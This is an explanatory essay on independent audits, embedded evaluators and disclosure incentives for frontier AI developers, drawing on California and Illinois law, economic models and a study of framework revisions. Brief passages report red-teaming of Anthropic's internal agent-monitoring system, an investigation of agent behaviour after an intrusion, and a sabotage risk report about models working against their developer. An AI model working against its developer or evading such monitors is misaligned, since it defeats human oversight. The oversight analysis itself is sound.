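Most outside testers use a model through an external interface before its release. They can see how it responds to their questions, but not whether the developer would notice if it misbehaved on the company's own computers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar work. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections.

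METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The assessment covered only a small part of Anthropic's work.

The second took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site gave the investigators more context than they would have had from outside, but OpenAI still controlled much of the evidence.

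Dario Amodei has since committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. The public will benefit only if it learns what they find. Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publication, which would tell readers very different things about Larch:

| What the public receives | What readers would learn about Larch |
|---|---|
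| Nothing about the review | Not even that outsiders had looked |
| A statement that a review took place | That outsiders came, but not what they examined or found |
| A summary report | The main findings, with little evidence for judging them |
| A detailed report | The scope, findings, evidence and limits, and which advice Larch has not followed |

The second option is the most likely to mislead people. Larch could truthfully say experts had spent a month in its offices, and readers might assume the experts were satisfied.

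Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see it first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unflattering. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. If they found a serious problem that the developer did not fix, they would take it to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government if that failed.

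### An outside review of a risk report

An outside reviewer can also examine a company's written argument. METR did this with Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by working against the company's wishes. METR saw material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. It agreed with the overall risk estimate but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

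This kind of partial agreement is more informative than a pass. Suppose Larch argues that its model is safe because the model lacks a dangerous ability, shows no tendency to cause harm, and would be caught if it tried. A reviewer who accepts only the first reason may still agree that today's model is safe, but should expect the argument to fail once the model becomes more capable, a warning that readers would miss if they saw only the verdict.

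Anthropic has since proposed that the law require such reviews. Its proposal, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would give the evaluator the unredacted risk report, the most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish its view of the report's rigour, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any key claims it disagreed with. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish criticism, including of the developer's conduct during the review. A reviewer who reads a report still depends on the facts in it, so the review would work best alongside an inspection of the records.

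### California's voluntary audits

California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025. A year later it enacted two laws about who may audit AI systems, but still did not require any developer to hire an auditor.

The first, SB 813, began as a liability shield. Under the March 2025 version, a developer could have defeated a lawsuit over injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

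The committee replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. That would have helped developers much less, because people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, and they could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the defence nor the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can therefore show the jury the audit, and the injured person can point out what the auditor failed to examine.

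The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. The rule is sensible, but auditors could still go wrong the way Gujarat's did, because they know a bad report could lose them next year's work even if no contract says so.

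The second law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California to register with the state from January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Larch follows its framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires Larch to follow it.

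Registered auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or have a financial interest that could be expected to impair their independence. Nobody may audit a company while negotiating for a job there, or within 12 months of working for it on the matter under audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The enacted version lets them join once the audit is finished, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later may still be lenient with the company.

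The auditor must give the company a report that includes the matters it did not assess and any material gaps in its access. It must keep its supporting documents for ten years. The state can investigate complaints about auditors and remove them from the register. But it has no programme like Gujarat's for repeating a random sample of audits, so it may never learn of a false report that suits both the auditor and the client.

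### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's law, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls for compliance, as in a financial attestation.

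The company must publish a redacted summary of the audit report and share it with the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a company first grows large enough to qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no such requirement in New York or California.

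TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex may be the kind of case it meant, because an auditor would have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's framework.

The audit would still have been useful because the auditor could have found out when OpenAI adopted its narrower reading and whether staff had objected, which outsiders could not do. The auditor could then have reported that the framework was ambiguous and left a court to decide what it meant. In Illinois, that report would have gone to the Attorney General.

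### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

These are also the main elements of Sarbanes-Oxley, which makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. But that law carries penalties and created a separate body to inspect auditors' work. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that signed it can still choose an undemanding auditor or show a good one very little.

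Signing may still have legal effects. A listed company that tells investors an external auditor checks its safety controls is making a factual claim, and it could be liable under Rule 10b-5 if it knew the auditor had never started work.

### Cost and delay

Outside checking costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Audit fees would be extra. But a $5 million fee would be 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that Illinois will require to have an audit. Anthropic earned $5 million about every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

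The demand on employees' time is a more serious problem, because those who can answer an auditor's questions are often preparing the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a designated contact at the company. Evaluators who stayed all year would also not have to relearn the company's systems for every model.

### Secrets

Evaluators working on site at a developer may see valuable secrets, including some unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site assessment may put more intellectual property at risk than remote testing. They propose supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects, restricting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor. On-site work is safer in another respect, because the company doesn't have to send its most sensitive material anywhere.

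Companies already accept this kind of risk when they have something to gain. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. A developer that gives a prospective investor access to its records will find it hard to argue that it could trust no safety auditor with them.

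### Too few qualified auditors

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because AI auditing is still immature. It objected that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors and did not require independent validation of their methods. It preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, but companies would carry these out themselves, so the lack of outside checking would remain.

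Qualified auditors are scarce. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to certify models under the original bill. Many of the people who call for more audits, including some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, work for groups that could be paid to do them. That is a good reason for someone else to set the standards, though it doesn't make these people wrong.

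Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists, and that an accreditation programme certify auditors for particular kinds of work. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects financial auditors. Much of an audit requires skills that are easier to find. An experienced investigator who knows little biology can find out whether Larch ran a test ten times and published one result. Scarce specialists could then spend their time judging whether the test was any good.

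### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none, because people are less careful when they think someone has checked. In Gujarat, auditors reported that nearly all the factories met the limit for particulates, when most of them exceeded it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that private certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The Business Software Alliance added that customers and courts might trust an auditor merely because the state had designated it.

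Defenders of audits reply that auditors should be independent and their reports precise. Evidence from Gujarat supports them on independence, since the same audit firms reported far more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. Random assignment would be harder to arrange in frontier AI, which has few developers and few auditors, but developers could still pay into a common fund and let a public body choose from a list of qualified auditors. Neither California nor the White House accord requires such an arrangement.

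AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, but only in the report they give to the company. Larch could therefore publish the favourable conclusion without disclosing what the auditor never saw. If the auditor never saw the biology tests, the announcement would be misleading about catastrophic risk. California could then sue Larch under SB 53, but only if it learned of the omission.

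## Whether liability makes companies more candid or more silent

Critics of laws against misleading statements argue that these laws discourage companies from running safety tests that auditors could examine and from publishing the results. Prosecutors and investors can challenge a detailed safety finding as misleading, but they have much less to challenge if the company says nothing. *Macquarie* strengthens this objection because it held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b). Larch's lawyers might therefore advise the company to cut its system card to the minimum that California requires.

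The objection holds only if a company loses little by staying silent. How much it loses depends on what readers conclude from the silence, which economists have studied since the early 1980s.

### Why silence can be the worst answer

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may reveal everything even if no law requires it. Suppose every developer has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly across the scale. A higher score means a safer model, unlike on Larch's multiple-choice test. Each developer can publish its true score or say nothing, and wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

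If no developer published its score, readers would assume that each model had the average score of 50. Every developer with a higher score would then gain by publishing it. Readers would infer that the remaining developers all scored below 50 and would assume an average of 25. Developers between 25 and 50 would then publish too, and the estimate for the rest would fall to 12.5. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Readers then assume that any silent developer has the lowest possible score, so withholding a score doesn't protect any developer.

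Unraveling works only if readers can believe what companies publish. If developers could invent their scores without penalty, they would all claim perfect scores and readers would ignore them. Liability for false statements helps make a good score worth publishing, so abolishing it would be a poor way to encourage candour.

### When silence is safe

Companies often keep bad news to themselves. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing future earnings, such as earnings forecasts, because investors may not know whether the manager has it. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no result to report.

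In the example, let *p* be the share of developers that hold a result. A developer with a result publishes it only if the score is above a cut-off, *c*, equal to the score that readers infer from silence. The silent developers are those without a result, whose models average 50, and those hiding a score below *c*, whose models average *c*/2. Readers therefore infer:

*c* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*c*/100)(*c*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*c*/100)]

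The solution is *c* = 100√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). If half of developers hold results, the cut-off is about 41. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no result and about 21 because they are hiding one. The first group averages 50 and the second about 21, so silent developers average about 41 overall, as readers assume.

| Developers holding a result, out of 100 | Cut-off | Silent with no result | Silent and hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
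|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 90 | 24 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 99 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None are silent |

More testing can at first slightly increase the number of hidden results. When the number of developers with results rises from 50 to 90, the number hiding one rises from 21 to 22, because many more developers have something to hide. Hiding becomes rare only when nearly every developer has a result and readers know it.

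### A duty to test and a duty to say so

A duty to test would lower the cut-off to 0 if every developer obeyed and readers were sure of it. If readers suspected that some developers had skipped the test, a company with a bad score could still pass for one of them.

If developers must say whether they have tested, those with bad results can no longer pass as untested by staying silent. A developer that admits to having a score but won't publish it can expect readers to assume the worst. If it falsely denies having tested, it has made a false statement of fact, which is much easier to punish than an omission. But this duty alone would discourage testing. Readers would assume that a developer that truthfully reported no test had the average score of 50, so a company that suspected its model was dangerous would do better not to test it. The duty to say whether one has tested therefore works best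 alongside a duty to test.

Readers of California's transparency reports can tell that Larch assessed its model somehow, but not whether it also ran a harder trial or ran the published test ten times, so the uncertainty that Dye described remains for each test. A developer could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing a list of every test it started, with the dates and the number of runs, even if it withheld some results for security. Signatories of the European Code of Practice must give the AI Office all relevant results, but the public does not receive them.

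Readers also need to know what to look for to notice an omission. Few chatbot users would notice that a system card has no shutdown test, but a regulator or a rival developer might. Staying silent is therefore less risky for a company when its readers are the general public than when they are specialists.

### What the fear of lawsuits changes

The example has so far assumed that publishing carries no penalty. Suppose instead that a developer expects publishing an honest score to bring legal trouble as bad for it as losing 10 points in readers' opinion. The cut-off then rises from 41 to 52 if half of developers have results, and from 0 to 20 if all of them do.

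The critics are right that liability can cause silence, but in this example the silence comes from the fear of being sued over an honest statement. If the law reliably punished only lies, honest developers would have no legal costs to fear, and the cut-off would not move. But courts make mistakes, and a company can spend millions defending a lawful statement.

*When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News* (Kinni 2023) describes a model by Anne Beyer of Stanford and Ronald Dye, who wrote the 1985 paper, in which managers disclose more when half-truths are banned. Suppose Larch has a good result on biology and a bad one on shutdown. If half-truths are legal, it can publish both results, only the good one, or neither. A ban removes the option of publishing only the good one, and Larch might respond by publishing neither. In the model, though, the ban also changes how investors react. When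 half-truths are legal, they suspect that a worse fact lies behind every piece of good news and discount what they hear. Under an enforced ban they can be less sceptical, so it becomes worthwhile to publish results that are only fairly good.

Beyer and Dye also modelled a duty to update earlier statements when new information contradicts them. In their model, the duty increased later disclosure without reducing managers' initial disclosure. But Kinni notes that companies may have no duty to update a vague statement, which gives them a reason to be vague. Beyer is reluctant to base policy on the models, partly because real investors may not be fully rational.

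### Protecting honest disclosure

Legislators can make candour less risky in several ways. The most direct is SB 53's good-faith exception, which reduces what an honest developer can expect to lose by publishing. The exception disadvantages people who relied on a statement that was sincere, reasonable and wrong, because the state cannot penalise the company under SB 53's ban on false statements. It also makes cases depend on what employees believed, which may discourage them from putting their doubts in writing.

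The exception protects the developer, but outside testers may also fear lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, and would make auditors' protection depend on whether they follow established best practice. They want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible for a harmful mistake.

Confidential filing, which California uses for assessments of internal models, lets a company tell officials things it would not tell competitors or attackers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an annual report on critical safety incidents, using only anonymised and combined information. The public may therefore learn how many incidents there were but not which company had them. Confidentiality also means that only a few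 officials can notice a suspicious gap in a filing, and they may lack the time or expertise to spot it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because regulators can consult the written record if a safety claim later proves false. It also suggests that developers could produce public versions of their confidential reports with fairly little effort by redacting them, though it does not estimate how much staff time this would take. A written record discourages outright lies, but it can also encourage a developer to write "we assessed the risk and found it acceptable", which would be hard to prove false later.

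A privilege for internal audits would let a company withhold its own critical reviews from opponents in court. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) sets out the usual argument for encouraging self-audits, which is that companies can do them better and more cheaply than regulators but fear that the findings will be used against them. Some American states have created such a privilege for environmental audits, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has refused to. Companies can already get some of this protection by having lawyers direct an investigation.

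For frontier AI, a broad privilege would have serious drawbacks. The strongest evidence against Boeing was what its safety board had concluded before the press release. If a privilege had covered that conclusion, the SEC would have found it much harder to show that Boeing's assurance was misleading. A privilege also encourages companies to look for problems but not to report them. In the earlier example, more developers would have results, but readers would know no more about them. A narrower privilege could protect a reviewer's frank criticism of Larch's methods while leaving the test records open to investigators.

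Whistleblower protection, by contrast, makes hiding a result riskier. According to the same committee analysis, SB 53 protects safety staff who report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the disclosure rules. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The provision does not mention journalists. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees, such as a salesperson who spots a false claim, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

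Leaks have little effect on candour unless companies are penalised for concealment itself. Suppose half of developers hold results and one hidden result in four comes out. If readers only learn the true score, the company is no worse off than if it had published. The cut-off for publishing even rises slightly, from 41 to 43, because readers have less reason to suspect the companies that are still silent. If a company caught hiding a score loses a further 30 points, the cut-off falls to 33. The penalty could be a fine for breaking a duty to disclose, or lost trust. Whistleblower protection has drawbacks, since an employee may be mistaken or reveal genuine secrets, and nervous managers may show worrying results to fewer people.

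The last tool is a reduced penalty for a company that reports its own violation. According to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, state programmes for environmental violations vary, and some offer only modest reductions. Under the federal version, the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties and loosely assures companies that it will not recommend criminal prosecution. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own audits or compliance system, report it within 21 days, usually fix it within 60, and prevent it from happening again. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent and substantial danger.

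The drawback is that some companies escape punishment they deserve, and the information they give in return may have little value. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations reported under the policy with those that EPA enforcement detected. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and they involved paperwork more often and emissions less often than the detected ones.

Copying the policy directly would also work badly for frontier AI. The EPA excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. SB 53 requires Larch to follow its framework, including the tests in it, so a violation found through those tests would probably not qualify. An AI version would need to reward developers for reporting such findings early, perhaps with a smaller penalty reduction.

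### Factories that reported themselves

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined whether facilities behaved better after using the Audit Policy. Because pollution might have been falling everywhere, the study compared each facility that had reported itself with others that had not. These were in the same industry and had had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had reported themselves. The study followed them from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

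The main measure was the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. After disclosing a violation, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, when the average had been 1.7. Inspectors also visited them 17% less often. The EPA had not promised fewer inspections, and some of its staff told the researchers that a disclosure made them more suspicious.

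The benefit appeared only among facilities with clean records over the previous two years. Those that reported themselves had 23% fewer releases and 23% fewer inspections. Among facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance, and inspections did not change detectably. Inspectors seem to have given more credit to the facilities where self-reporting came with fewer releases. But the difference in releases between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so the study is weak evidence that self-reporting does nothing for companies with bad records.

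The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concludes more broadly in its abstract that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. It also concludes that the relief from inspections was warranted.

Matching cannot show that disclosure caused the improvement. A new manager might have decided to disclose an old violation and also to replace the old tanks. Facilities also report their own abnormal releases to the EPA, so part of the fall could reflect less reporting rather than fewer releases. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) studied auditing instead of disclosure and found no significant long-run effect on compliance among factories in Michigan. It also found that facilities with poor records were less likely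 to audit themselves.

Together these studies suggest that lenient treatment mostly attracts companies with small problems and fairly good management. That still lets a regulator spend more time on other companies, but it will not bring in those with the most to hide. Toffel and Short also cite earlier research showing that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced more scrutiny. An AI regulator that offered leniency but rarely inspected anyone should expect few disclosures.

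### Reporting since the duties took effect

No published study appears to have measured whether frontier developers' system cards have become shorter or vaguer since California's duties took effect in January 2026. The fall in transparency scores that Wan and colleagues recorded came in 2025, so those duties cannot have caused it.

The closest measurement concerns safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checked, for each material change, whether a reader could learn from the company's own account of the revision that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and those accounts did not make this clear for 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the general kind of commitment affected.

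About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. This fits the cut-off example, since companies gain more by announcing good news, but it does not prove that anyone meant to hide the other changes. Employees may write about the changes they are proudest of.

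Companies failed to identify 60% of changes in three revisions before 2026 and 67% in five later revisions. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly over the same period, from 78% to 72%. The frameworks studied included Anthropic's own, and Zhu used versions of Anthropic's Claude to code the changes and check the coding. No other person coded them independently.

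Companies were already making vague revisions before SB 53. In 2025 Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The company replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires companies to justify a material change but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic's marked-up copy of one revision showed all five material changes, but the written summaries published with it did not identify two of them.

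Another Californian law, AB 2013, shows that a duty to publish can produce little detail. It requires developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documents, but none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement. The paper did not measure whether these companies had said more before the law, so it cannot show that the duty made them vaguer.

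A better test would score system cards from before and after January 2026 against a fixed checklist, such as the STREAM standard, and compare developers that SB 53 covers with those it does not. The results would still be hard to interpret, because there are few large developers and their models and testing methods have changed at the same time as the law. Counting pages would be easier but less informative, since a long card can still be vague.
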